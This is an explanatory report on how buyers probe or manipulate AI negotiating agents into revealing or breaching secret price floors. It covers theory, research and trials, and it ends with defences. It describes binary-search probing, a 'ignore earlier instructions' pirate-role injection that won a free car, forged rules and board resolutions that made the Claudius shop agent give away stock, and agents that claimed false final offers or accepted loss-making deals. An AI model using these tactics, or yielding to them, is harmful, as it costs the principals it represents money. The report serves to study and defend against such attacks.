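The most credible attacker is a model trained to get low prices, like Liu and colleagues' buyer. It outscored GPT-5.4 against every seller in their tests, although it wasn't shown to be able to estimate a seller's floor. Training took about 30,000 simulated negotiations with an openly available model, which a company that buys or sells a lot online could probably manage. If the company knew which model its counterparts used, it could train against that model.

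Such an attacker would be more likely to open very low with the laptop agent, make a couple of large raises and claim that its last offer is final than to raise its offer by $10 at a time like the patient buyer. This approach depends on the seller being willing to lower its price. Against the stubborn seller, the trained buyer closed only 40% of the possible deals.

A model might be more dangerous when paired with a statistical program, which could estimate the seller's floor while the model wrote the messages. Qian and colleagues suggest this combination, though to improve trading rather than to attack anyone. It is still a guess whether it would work against a language-model seller, but the program would have more replies to learn from if it could bargain with the same agent again.

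## Bargaining again with the same counterpart

A buyer who knows that the laptop agent's floor is $600 can pay $610 instead of $750, which saves $140. If the principal refurbishes laptops and sells the buyer one every week, the buyer can save that amount each time but has to find the floor only once. Over 20 sales the knowledge is worth up to $2,800, so the buyer can afford to lose some money while looking for the floor. Acceptances also become more useful, because the buyer can use each one to choose next week's offer.

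### Finding a floor by halving

Suppose the buyer knows only that the agent's floor lies between $500 and $1,000, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer a week. The agent accepts any offer at or above its floor and refuses anything lower. Each week the buyer offers the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Week | Offer | Reply | Remaining range for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750.00 | Accepts | $500.00 to $750.00 |
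| 2 | $625.00 | Accepts | $500.00 to $625.00 |
| 3 | $562.50 | Refuses | $562.50 to $625.00 |
| 4 | $593.75 | Refuses | $593.75 to $625.00 |
| 5 | $609.38 | Accepts | $593.75 to $609.38 |
| 6 | $601.56 | Accepts | $593.75 to $601.56 |
| 7 | $597.66 | Refuses | $597.66 to $601.56 |

Seven halvings divide the original $500 range by 128, which leaves less than $4. Two more offers would bring it under $1.

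The search costs the buyer only $36. With a limit of $900, it gains $1,014 from the four laptops it buys in these weeks, and it would have gained $1,050 from buying seven at $750. From week 8 it can offer $601.56 and gain about $298 on each laptop.

Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, call a customer who answers this way naive, because the customer responds to today's price and ignores how the answer affects later ones. In their paper, as in most of this literature, the seller names the prices and only the buyer knows the buyer's top price. A patient seller can then learn a naive buyer's top price and charge it every time. The same logic applies to the laptop example, where the roles are swapped.

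### The ratchet effect

An agent that cares about later sales has a reason to refuse some profitable offers. Suppose the seller's floor is its cost per laptop, which is either $600 or $800. The buyer values each laptop at $1,000, doesn't know the cost, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer in each of two periods.

Take a first offer below $800. Only a low-cost seller could accept it, so accepting reveals the low cost. The buyer then offers $600 in the second period, and the seller gains nothing more. If the seller refuses and the buyer concludes that the cost is $800, the second offer is $800, which gives a low-cost seller $200. Let δ be the weight the seller puts on the second period. It accepts a first offer p only if

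p − 600 ≥ 200δ, or p ≥ $600 + $200δ.

The seller holds out for $780 when δ is 0.9 and for $700 when δ is 0.5. A short-sighted seller, whose δ is zero, accepts $600. δ can also represent the probability of a second sale, since Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, show that the two interpretations are mathematically equivalent in their long-run model.

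In repeated dealings, a party that has revealed it would accept less gets worse terms later, so a party that expects this tries to hide how little it would accept. This is called the ratchet effect, a name that comes from economic planning. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) described planners who used a firm's current performance to set its future targets, so a good year led to a harder target. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analysed the case in which the planner can't commit in advance to how it will revise the terms.

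The buyer gains less when the seller is forward-looking. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 75% chance that the seller's cost is $600, and both sides use a δ of 0.9. Against a short-sighted seller, the buyer can open at $600 and expect to gain $615 over the two periods. Against a forward-looking seller, the buyer's best opening offer is $780, and its expected gain falls to $480.

A forward-looking seller may also answer at random. In an earlier version of their paper, Freixas and colleagues (1983) showed that an efficient firm weighs the profit it loses by posing as inefficient against the better terms it would get later. Depending on how the two compare, the firm hides its efficiency, reveals it or randomises between hiding and revealing.

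In the laptop example, a low-cost seller randomises if the buyer opens at $700. If it always accepted, the buyer would take a refusal as proof that the cost was $800 and offer that next, so refusing would pay better. If it always refused, the buyer would learn nothing from the refusal, still think $600 the more likely cost, and offer $600 next, so accepting would pay better. In the stable outcome, the low-cost seller accepts two thirds of the time. After a refusal, the buyer then considers the two costs equally likely, and offers $800 just often enough to make accepting and refusing equally profitable for the low-cost seller.

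Adding a third sale makes it much harder for the buyer to learn the seller's cost at the start. A low-cost seller that revealed its cost in the first sale would now give up $200 in each of two later periods, so with δ at 0.9 it would need a first price of $942. But a high-cost seller would also accept $942 and then refuse the low offers that followed, so the buyer could no longer tell from an acceptance which type of seller it faced.

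Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a seller and buyer in a long relationship who may be unable to promise not to exploit what trade reveals. According to Devanur and colleagues, that paper and a later extension by Schmidt show that the seller charges the lowest possible price in all but the last few rounds. In the laptop example, the buyer would pay $800 almost every week even if the cost was $600. Devanur and colleagues also give a more general case, in which the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller's total revenue over n rounds stays below a fixed amount however large n is, while a seller who could commit to a price at the start would earn n/4.

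These results assume that the side naming the price recognises its counterpart. Liang's lecture notes, *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, compare the model with a version in which buyers are anonymous. In that version, the seller does as well without commitment as with it, because a buyer whom the seller can't identify next time has no reason to refuse a good price today.

### Learning from someone who may be lying

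A buyer that uses the halving method without expecting lies can overpay badly. Suppose the laptop agent's floor is still $600, but it refuses everything below $850. The seven offers become $750, $875, $812.50, $843.75, $859.38, $851.56 and $847.66, and the buyer concludes that the floor is about $850. Over those seven weeks the agent earns a total of $786 above its floor, compared with $186 when it answered honestly. After that it earns about $252 a week above its floor instead of less than $2.

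Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem in online advertising, where a website may sell thousands of slots a day to the same advertiser. They point out that a seller using an ordinary learning algorithm is vulnerable, because if the advertiser refuses every price above a tiny amount, the algorithm soon settles on that amount, and one that learns faster settles on it sooner. They also cite earlier evidence that advertisers in search-engine auctions behave strategically and that sellers earn less as a result.

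In one of their remedies, the seller starts at the highest price, cuts it by a small fixed percentage after each refusal and keeps it unchanged after an acceptance. For 10,000 rounds, their formula gives a cut of about 1%. A buyer can do the equivalent by spreading concession probing over many sales. It starts low, raises its offer slightly after each refusal and stops raising it once the agent accepts.

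The small steps here measure the floor precisely and also give the agent less reason to hold out. Suppose the agent values each week's profit at 90% of the week before, and the relationship has no fixed end. If it refuses an offer, it loses that week's profit but raises every later price by one step. It does best to accept once its profit is nine times the step. With $6 steps it holds out until about $654, and with $1 steps only until $609. But if the buyer starts at $500, $6 steps leave them without a laptop for 26 weeks and $1 steps for 109.

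This works only against an impatient counterpart. If the agent valued each week at 99% of the one before, it would hold out for 99 times the step, which is $594 even with $6 steps. Amin and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. They measure the seller's loss against what it would earn by charging the best fixed price to an honest buyer. With prices between 0 and 1, the loss in the worst case is at least one twelfth of

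1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

where T is the number of rounds and γ is the weight the buyer puts on each round relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 the sum never exceeds 10. With γ at 1 it equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever pricing algorithm the seller uses. A seller can still get honest answers from a perfectly patient buyer by choosing its prices at random, but only because it then makes no use of the answers.

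### Rehearsing against a model of the opponent

None of this theory is about language models. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a Google Research paper from February 2026 by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested whether they could improve by bargaining repeatedly with the same opponent. (This is a different group from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who trained the buyer on price.)

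The paper uses two games, and each negotiation lasts up to ten turns. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 43 bargains with a buyer whose budget is 63. In the other, each player has 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of a resource it values at 2.5 per unit. The two players' holdings and valuations are reversed, so if they swap the 25 units that each values less, each gains 50.

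Experience alone didn't help the agents much. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played the buyer-seller game 20 times under each of 49 combinations of instructions, with access to the history of earlier negotiations. Under most combinations, the average reward in the last five negotiations was about the same as in the first five.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then added a method based on fictitious play, a game-theory idea in which a player assumes that the opponent will keep behaving as it has on average. A second language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. Before each move, the agent thinks of five strategies and writes a reply for each. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation from each reply, with the second model as the opponent, and sends the reply that led to the highest simulated reward. When the second model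 is unsure how the opponent would respond, its instructions are to assume the response that is best for the agent.

The opponents were live models that also had the full history. In the main tests, the agent's rewards rose more, and more consistently, over successive negotiations than with the other methods. The next table shows gains against a Gemini 2.5 Flash opponent, relative to the same model with no added method. In the middle column, the model wrote several replies and used the history to pick one, but didn't rehearse. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't state the unit, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing methods.

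| Model and role | Longer thinking | Choosing among replies | Rehearsing with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | – | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | – | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Rehearsal did best in every row, but the size of its advantage varied. The Qwen3 seller got nearly all of its gain from choosing among several replies, so its model of the opponent seems to have added little. The Qwen3 buyer gained much more from rehearsal. In a separate test with Gemini, rehearsing four candidate replies used about eleven times as much text as the plain model, and rehearsing more than four brought no clear improvement.

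As the history grew, the stand-in became better at identifying which reply would work best against the real opponent. This is direct evidence that earlier negotiations make a language-model agent more predictable. Nobody measured an estimate of the agent's limit, so the result doesn't show that the attacker learned it.

The gains may have come mostly from learning how the opponent behaves. The buyer using rehearsal still did well when the experimenters drew a new production cost for the seller before each negotiation, which left no fixed cost to discover. Agents using rehearsal also beat opponents that used a model's prediction of the other side's private cost or budget. Both results fit the earlier finding from TERMS-Bench that better estimates of hidden facts often did little to improve a model's results.

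Liu, Wang and colleagues kept the instructions general to see whether the agents could improve on their own. In an appendix, they mention that they could instead have told the seller to raise its price by a constant amount in each negotiation until it reached the buyer's threshold. Testing this obvious attack would come close to measuring concession probing across repeated deals.

### No memory, and many copies

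The ratchet effect protects only an agent that takes future deals into account. Suppose the laptop agent starts each week from the same prompt, with a floor of $600, an instruction to get a good price and no record of earlier weeks. It has no reason to turn down $625 today to get a better price next month, and it can't notice that the buyer's offers have been closing in on $600. In these respects it is like the short-sighted seller, so the halving method should work on it. This prediction is based on the agent's setup, not on an experiment.

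Real agents, like Deng and colleagues' seller, sometimes refuse offers above their floors, so halving would find the lowest price the agent usually accepts, which may be well above its floor. That price is nearly as useful to the buyer, which wants to know how little it can pay.

Memory alone may not solve the problem. The plain Gemini agents had a record of every earlier negotiation but mostly failed to improve. An agent would also need to work out what the buyer will learn from its acceptance today. Its instructions would have to make later sales matter too, because it has no reason to hold out if its principal rewards or checks only single sales.

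A buyer may not need to bargain repeatedly with the same agent. It could practise its offers and messages on copies of the agent's model, as in the earlier discussion of Bayesian estimation, before it meets the real agent. The agent can't prevent this by refusing early offers to influence later ones, because the practice happens on the copies. The copies don't contain the principal's actual floor, so the buyer still has to infer it from the live conversation.

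Liu, Wang and colleagues didn't test a close copy of the opponent as the stand-in. They always used a different model, and deliberately chose the smaller Flash-Lite when two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played each other. But they prove a result that suggests why a close copy would help. On a scale where the largest reward is 1, the error in a rehearsal's predicted reward is at most the sum of the stand-in's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. If each error is 0.05 and the opponent has five turns left, the prediction is off by at most 0.25. A copy with nearly the right prompt should have smaller errors than a different model.

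### What makes past deals less informative

Random variation in an agent's replies can mislead a buyer that halves the range. Suppose the laptop agent refuses any offer below $600 and accepts each offer above it only 90% of the time. The sequence in the table needs four acceptances, and the chance of getting all four is about 66%. A single wrong refusal permanently removes the true floor from the buyer's range. But if each refusal is independent, the buyer can repeat the offer the following week, and the chance of two wrong refusals in a row is only 1%. Repeating offers adds a few weeks, and it doesn't help against an agent that consistently behaves as if its floor were $850.

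When an agent's limit changes between deals, old information becomes less valuable but not worthless. If the laptop floor varies between $550 and $650 from week to week, a buyer that has learned this range can always offer $650 and never pay the agent more than $100 above its floor. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) examines sellers who adjust later prices to earlier purchases. It finds that the ratchet effect eliminates the gains from this practice for any degree of persistence in buyers' values, though the effect need not arise when the values are negatively correlated. Even a partial link between this week's limit and next week's can therefore be enough to make a forward-looking customer cautious. The rehearsal experiment suggests that an opponent can exploit the habits of an agent that isn't forward-looking, even when the agent's limit is new each time.

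Competing buyers can protect a seller more directly. If another customer will pay $720 for the laptop, the seller's fallback is $720, and a buyer who has learned the old $600 floor can't use it. This requires that the agent know about the other offer and that its principal update the floor. Competition also makes it harder to tailor prices to one counterpart. Devanur and colleagues describe follow-up work in which a seller must post a single price for several customers, and so can make less use of what any one of them reveals. The seller's revenue then recovers to a constant fraction of what it could earn by committing to its prices in advance.

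Having several counterparts can also discourage the stronger party from exploiting what it learns. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), links between the relationships help the stronger party keep its promises. One of the paper's examples is a retailer whose suppliers hide their true costs from it. These links can help even if the retailer has no competitors.

A reputation for firmness is worth most when many deals remain. Suppose the laptop agent can sell at $750 as long as the buyer thinks it is firm, but only at $610 once it has given in. With ten more sales to come, each weighted at 90% of the one before, the reputation is worth about $821. Refusing an offer of $740 costs $140 today, so the agent should refuse if accepting would destroy its reputation. In the last sale, the agent has no future deals to protect and should take any profitable offer.

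The buyer also has to believe that the firmness might be real. Patel and colleagues show that the presence of some naive customers can make a bluff more credible, because a seller whose price is refused can't tell whether the customer is bluffing or is naive and really can't pay that much. In their two-period model, adding naive customers to a fully sophisticated population can therefore lower the seller's revenue. If too many customers are naive, though, the seller earns more by setting its prices for them. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens once the naive share passes about 37%. With unlimited periods, Patel and colleagues also find equilibria in which the seller learns a good deal and earns substantial revenue, so bluffing doesn't always keep a limit hidden.

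A language-model agent's reputation may depend as much on its model as on its principal. A buyer who has tested many copies of a model and found that they all concede near their floor prices has little reason to believe that the next copy will be different. A shop that uses one agent for every customer has a similar problem, because a customer who gets a laptop for $620 can tell other customers.

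## Trials with people and real goods: a car seller, a shop and two staff markets

Most of the experiments so far set models against other models or against programs. People have more options, and between 2023 and 2026 they lied to language-model sellers about the goods, claimed authority they didn't have, and kept arguing for an entire evening. In other trials, agents traded real belongings on behalf of people who had to accept the results.

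Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) ran the earliest of these trials, reported in *Negotiating with LLMs*. They invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to buy an imaginary used car from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model. The 41 negotiations they collected lasted about eight minutes on average.

Schneider and colleagues told the model in its prompt that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000, and instructed it to open at $45,000, agree on a fair price and negotiate hard. They call the $10,000 a lower limit, but the buyers knew the same range and the prompt didn't forbid a lower price. A sale below $10,000 therefore shows poor judgement, but doesn't show that the model revealed a secret or disobeyed a set minimum.

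The average price was about $21,700. About a quarter of the buyers never got below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about a tenth got below $10,000. One buyer got the car for free, and in pre-testing the seller agreed to pay another buyer to take it. Only about 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal, but the average seems to include the rest, presumably at the last price discussed.

### Haggling and false claims

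Some buyers brought the price down by ordinary haggling and others by making things up. The table shows examples of both.

| What the buyer did | Seller's price before | Seller's price after |
|---|---|---|
| Typed only the numbers 9000, 20000 and 15000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Offered $20,000 and collection the same day | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Reopened the talks and offered $4,400 in instalments | $40,000 | $4,400 |
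| Complained of missing winter tyres and torn seats | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Pasted the same complaint about a missing airbag a second time | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The first buyer typed numbers without giving reasons. Each number brought a cut of $5,000, even the last, when the buyer lowered their own offer from $20,000 to $15,000 and the seller called this another step in the right direction. Typing bare numbers often won large cuts, but it couldn't bring the price down indefinitely. The cuts also gave no information about a limit, because they stayed the same size and the earlier method of extending a series of offers needs them to shrink.

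The second buyer added a sweetener, telling the seller that it could get rid of the car that day. This is much like offering to collect the laptop this evening, but the seller still refused. The two sides were $20,000 apart, so this refusal is little evidence of what a sweetener would do when they are close to a deal.

The instalment offer worked without any false claim. The buyer proposed $2,000 upfront and $100 a month for two years. The model correctly calculated the total as $4,400 and accepted, although its last asking price was $40,000. Perhaps the new form of payment drew the model's attention away from the total, but one conversation isn't enough to establish that.

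False claims worked partly because the seller had no information about its car. It made up the details, calling the car a BMW in one conversation and an Audi in another, so it had no basis for disputing a buyer's claim of rust. A shop's agent with an accurate description of its stock could dispute such claims more easily, though it might still not contradict the customer.

The pre-testing buyer got the most extreme result, apparently in a single conversation. This buyer said that the car was for use in Vietnam, where such cars sell for very little, and that it had no airbag. The price fell to about $21. The buyer then offered to sell the tyres for $400 and asked the seller to deduct that from the price. The seller calculated that it owed the buyer $379.17.

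Another person got the car for free by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and act as a kind-hearted pirate who had to give the car away to stop an atomic bomb from destroying the world. A buyer who uses an attack like this doesn't need to find out the seller's limit.

Schneider and colleagues write that buyers who sent shorter messages got better prices. However, the coefficient in their regression has the opposite sign if it is read like the others, so longer messages seem to have gone with lower prices. That would fit the examples, since buyers need more words to invent a defect than to offer a number.

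The seller's claims about its own limit were unreliable too. It had no price floor, yet it told one buyer that $40,000 was its final offer and another that $34,000 was. In a third conversation it called $10,000 final and then came down to $9,500. People still tended to believe it, and two or more refusals to go lower commonly led them to give up.

### A shop that gave away its stock

A shop has a more natural price floor, because selling an item for less than it cost loses money. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could research products online and order stock by email. Staff from Andon Labs, a partner company, refilled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

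The shop lost money. Anthropic says in its account of the second phase that mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Customers who can talk a shopkeeper into selling at a loss have pushed the price below its floor, even if they don't know what it paid for the goods.

The Wall Street Journal tried Claudius in its own newsroom in late 2025. Globes published a reporter's account in Hebrew as *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. Claudius started with $1,000, was told to make a profit, and could haggle with customers in the office chat. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of staff had access. The newspaper then let in nearly 70 journalists, and Claudius became less resistant as they haggled.

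One reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow University. Claudius eventually announced a giveaway meant to last a day. A colleague then told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, staff also staged a board resolution, which both Claudius and an AI supervisor called Seymour Cash accepted without question. Claudius lost more than $1,000 within three weeks.

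That figure reflects poor purchasing as well as poor bargaining, since Claudius gave away almost its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The journalists seem to have won their biggest concessions with stories and forged authority, which have little to do with working out a shop's costs.

The 140 messages are more relevant to concession probing. The Decoder says the failures may have occurred because very long chat histories overloaded the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. If so, a buyer who raises an offer by $10 at a time might benefit simply from prolonging the conversation, which could make the agent less likely to follow its instructions even if its replies reveal nothing about its floor. None of the trials tested this.

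Anthropic's own shop did better in its second phase. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, and revised the instructions using what it had learned from the first phase. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable after software updates and tighter controls, though the agents still fell for an illegal trade in onion futures. Because the model, the instructions and the controls all changed, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The newsroom trial suggests that an AI supervisor isn't enough on its own.

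### The same bicycle for $38 and $65

People tried to get the better of a model in the shop, but in Project Deal, the staff market mentioned earlier, models represented both sides. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. They couldn't intervene after that.

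Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. A second version also used only Opus. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. These were simulations, so nobody lost real money by being assigned Haiku.

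The fairest comparison covers 44 items that sold in both mixed versions, with Opus selling in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broader estimate, based on 161 items that sold at least twice, is that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are fairly large, since the median price was $12.

Gaps on individual items could be much wider. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60, because several interested agents bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and the buyer negotiated it down to $35. Part of the ruby gap therefore came from the first asking prices, before any buyer could have learned anything from Haiku's replies.

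Sellers also gave minimum prices in their interviews, so Anthropic could calculate how much of the gap between the asking price and the minimum an agent kept. It used this measure to check whether aggressive instructions helped. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found that the instructions had no significant effect. The main report doesn't use this measure to compare Opus with Haiku, so it doesn't show which model stayed further above its seller's minimum.

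### Why people didn't notice

The simplest explanation for the almost identical fairness ratings (4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku) is that used goods have no fixed price. Like the principal whose laptop sold for $610, the owner of a broken bicycle who gets $38 sees only a completed sale. To learn that the bicycle could have sold for $27 more, the owner would have to see a different agent sell it to the same person, which doesn't happen outside an experiment.

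But participants in Project Deal had more information than an ordinary seller would. The survey showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four versions and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sets of items also differed between versions, so someone might care more about getting a particular book than about a few dollars on each sale. Participants didn't know until the end that some of the agents had been weaker.

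The fairness scale may also have hidden some of the dissatisfaction. It ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Anthropic's description of the scale doesn't specify whether the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller. If they did, bad deals for Haiku's buyers and bad deals for its sellers would pull the average in opposite directions, and Haiku's average could be close to 4 even if many people thought their own deal was poor.

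### Two hundred staff swap books

In a second staff market, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books, without money, on an open trading floor. Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

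Half of the 201 participants' agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The French technology site Clubic reports that ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents using Opus scored 0.12 higher than those using Haiku. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

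So choosing the stronger model was worth about six times as much as telling the agent to be ruthless. This doesn't contradict the MIT competition, in which prompts had clear effects, because Project Swap compared only two sets of instructions, and even the cooperative agents were told to be fairly tough. (Clubic also reports that Anthropic is preparing norms for negotiating agents and has considered signed mandates from their users.)

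These scores come from Claude's estimate of what each person would like. Participants separately ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent could therefore bargain well and still get a book that its principal didn't particularly want.

Anthropic concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A longer interview would presumably help, but in an ordinary sale it would also give the agent more private information to reveal, including how badly its principal wanted the deal.

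### Bargaining with GPT-5.4 in Osaka

People may also bargain differently when they know the other side is a model. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, mostly students. Each played ten rounds of a game about dividing 100 points, which were worth real money. A third played against each other, and the rest against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

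The first player offers the second a share of the points. If the second player refuses, they make a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer. If the second player refuses that too, both get nothing. Each new stage multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

Two purely selfish players can work out the result by reasoning backward from the final stage. In that stage, the first player could keep almost all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36. The second player must therefore offer the first player 60 points in the counteroffer, because 60 × 0.6 is also 36. That leaves the second player with 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16, so the first player needs to offer only about 16 at the start.

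People offered far more than that, but they offered the model less than they offered each other, an average of 38.2 points compared with 41.7. They proposed an equal split to another person 27 times in 130 opening offers and to the model only 9 times. People playing against the model were also somewhat more likely to say afterwards that they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept, though this difference could be due to chance.

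For some participants, the model's earnings could determine another person's payment, which is closer to the case of an agent negotiating for a principal. These participants didn't make significantly higher offers on average, but they accepted 97.6% of the model's unequal opening offers, compared with 86.0% when nobody would receive its earnings. A principal might therefore benefit if the other side knows that the agent is negotiating for a person, at least when that side is human and is deciding whether to accept an offer.

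Outside the main experiment, Fu and colleagues also tested which offers the model would accept by giving it every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, with 100 independent trials of each. When it refused, it usually proposed that the first player take 60 points, which would be worth 36. The last column below shows what the first player could expect to earn based on these figures, assuming that the counteroffer is always 60 and that the first player accepts it.

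| Opening offer to the model | Chance that it accepts | First player's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

The model accepted almost every offer of about 39 points or more. The best of these four openings is 38, and people's average offer was close to it, at 38.2, even though they hadn't seen the map. Individual offers varied. When people moved first against the model, they earned an average of 56.3 points, so with the map they would have earned roughly five more points a round.

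The curve is gradual, so the model has no single threshold that one accepted or refused offer could reveal. Its refusals are also misleading. In the main experiment, when nobody received the model's earnings, it refused 20 opening offers, and each time its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had refused. For example, a model that refuses 30 points and then asks for 40 gets only 16 after the discount. Anyone who concluded from that refusal that 30 was below the model's limit would be wrong about what it stood to gain.

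This map is the closest any of these trials came to a systematic search for a limit, but researchers made it, rather than a participant trying to get a better deal. The model had no secret minimum to protect, and each trial recorded a single response without any haggling first. Nobody in the car sale, the shops, the staff markets or the Osaka laboratory searched step by step for a limit that an agent had been told to keep secret. Project Deal had most of what such a test would need, including real goods and minimum prices set by their owners, but Anthropic says it didn't make that market especially competitive or adversarial.

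## Ways to protect a limit, and what they cost

An agent can reveal its limit through what it says, its sequence of offers, or what it accepts and refuses. Most defences address only one of these routes, and most make the agent lose some deals.

### A temporary limit

Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) used an early defence in *ACE*, a negotiation coach in which learners practise buying things from GPT-4. The model shared too much when they gave it the full description of the seller's position, so they gave it a summary instead. Even then, buyers often pushed it to its walk-away price too easily.

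To protect the model's true limit, Shea and colleagues put a false one, which they call the subjective limit, in the prompt. It starts as a floor higher than the true one. After the first turn, the program resets the subjective limit to a price that gives up less than half of the remaining bargaining range. Several turns later, it replaces that price with the true limit.

Suppose the laptop agent's prompt gives a floor of $800 for its first two replies, $700 for the next two and $600 from the fifth reply on. The agent can't state the $600 floor in its first four replies because the figure isn't yet in its prompt, but from the fifth reply on it is as exposed as any other agent. A buyer who offers $610 every time gets four refusals and then, quite possibly, a deal. The temporary limit therefore slows the fall in the agent's offers, but a buyer who keeps going still reaches the floor.

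The delay may be enough to protect the limit in a short negotiation. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer could send at most six messages, so it would never have reached a true limit that appeared only at the seventh reply. But if a buyer with a limit of $690 gives up after three refusals, the principal loses a sale that would have benefited both sides.

Shea and colleagues' main experiment, with 374 people, compared ways of coaching the buyer, so it didn't test the temporary limit. But it found that better-prepared buyers could still bargain the agent down. In a second negotiation, over a summer sublease, people who had received the coach's feedback paid an average of $7,528, compared with $7,827 for people who had received none.

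### Strategies from outside the model

Another approach has the model write the messages but take its concession pattern from a program. *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, by Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, describes a model that must call a strategy program at least once per turn. It can choose a Boulware, equal-pace or conceder schedule, or one of two rules that imitate the opponent's recent offers. The program returns an offer or a response, and the model then decides what to do.

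Kitashima and colleagues tested this with o4-mini against nine negotiating programs. The two sides had to settle six terms with five options each, which gives 15,625 possible agreements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average result was 0.628 with the tools and 0.542 without them, an improvement of about 16%. The effect varied widely by opponent. Against AgentGG, the result rose from 0.376 to 0.628, but against AgentK it fell slightly. Kitashima and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model less often conceding too early or being too stubborn.

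This defence acts on the sequence of offers, since an opponent's friendly or insistent tone should have less influence on a price that a formula suggests. But the formula may make the agent's limit easier to infer. A buyer who recognises a Boulware schedule can calculate the floor from a few early prices, as in the laptop example. The model can switch strategies, which would disrupt that calculation, but the experiment measured results, not what opponents could infer. The agent could also still reveal its limit in what it says, because the model's preferences remain in its prompt.

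### Limits held in code

The surest way to stop a model from stating its limit is to withhold the limit from it. A separate program could store the $600 figure, give the model the lowest price it may currently propose, and accept or reject each offer from the buyer. The model then couldn't reveal the figure, whatever the buyer wrote.

Keeping the limit out of the agent's prompt would help against prompt injection in particular. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition used prompt injection to get private information out of its opponents. Agents usually have such information in their prompts, where an attack can reach it. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic used each participant's interview answers to write the agent's prompt.

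The separation has to be strict. If the model can ask the program about $650, $600 and $590, and learns that only the first two are acceptable, it knows the floor is between $590 and $600 and can reveal that. The program should therefore rule only on offers the buyer has actually made. The drawback is that an agent that can't tell whether $700 would earn its principal $100 or lose $50 has little basis for deciding how hard to push.

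A fixed acceptance rule in code is useful even if the model knows its limit. Erdogan and colleagues looked at the 13 loss-making prices that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept before their safeguard stopped it. In 11 cases, the model's written reasoning recommended rejection. One buyer valued the item at 41.4 and accepted a price of 55, just after calculating that it would lose 13.6. Another line in the prompt about respecting the limit probably wouldn't help a model that had already reached the right answer and then acted against it. A check in code can block the deal, and it would also have prevented all 55 sales below the floor in the five-model tournament.

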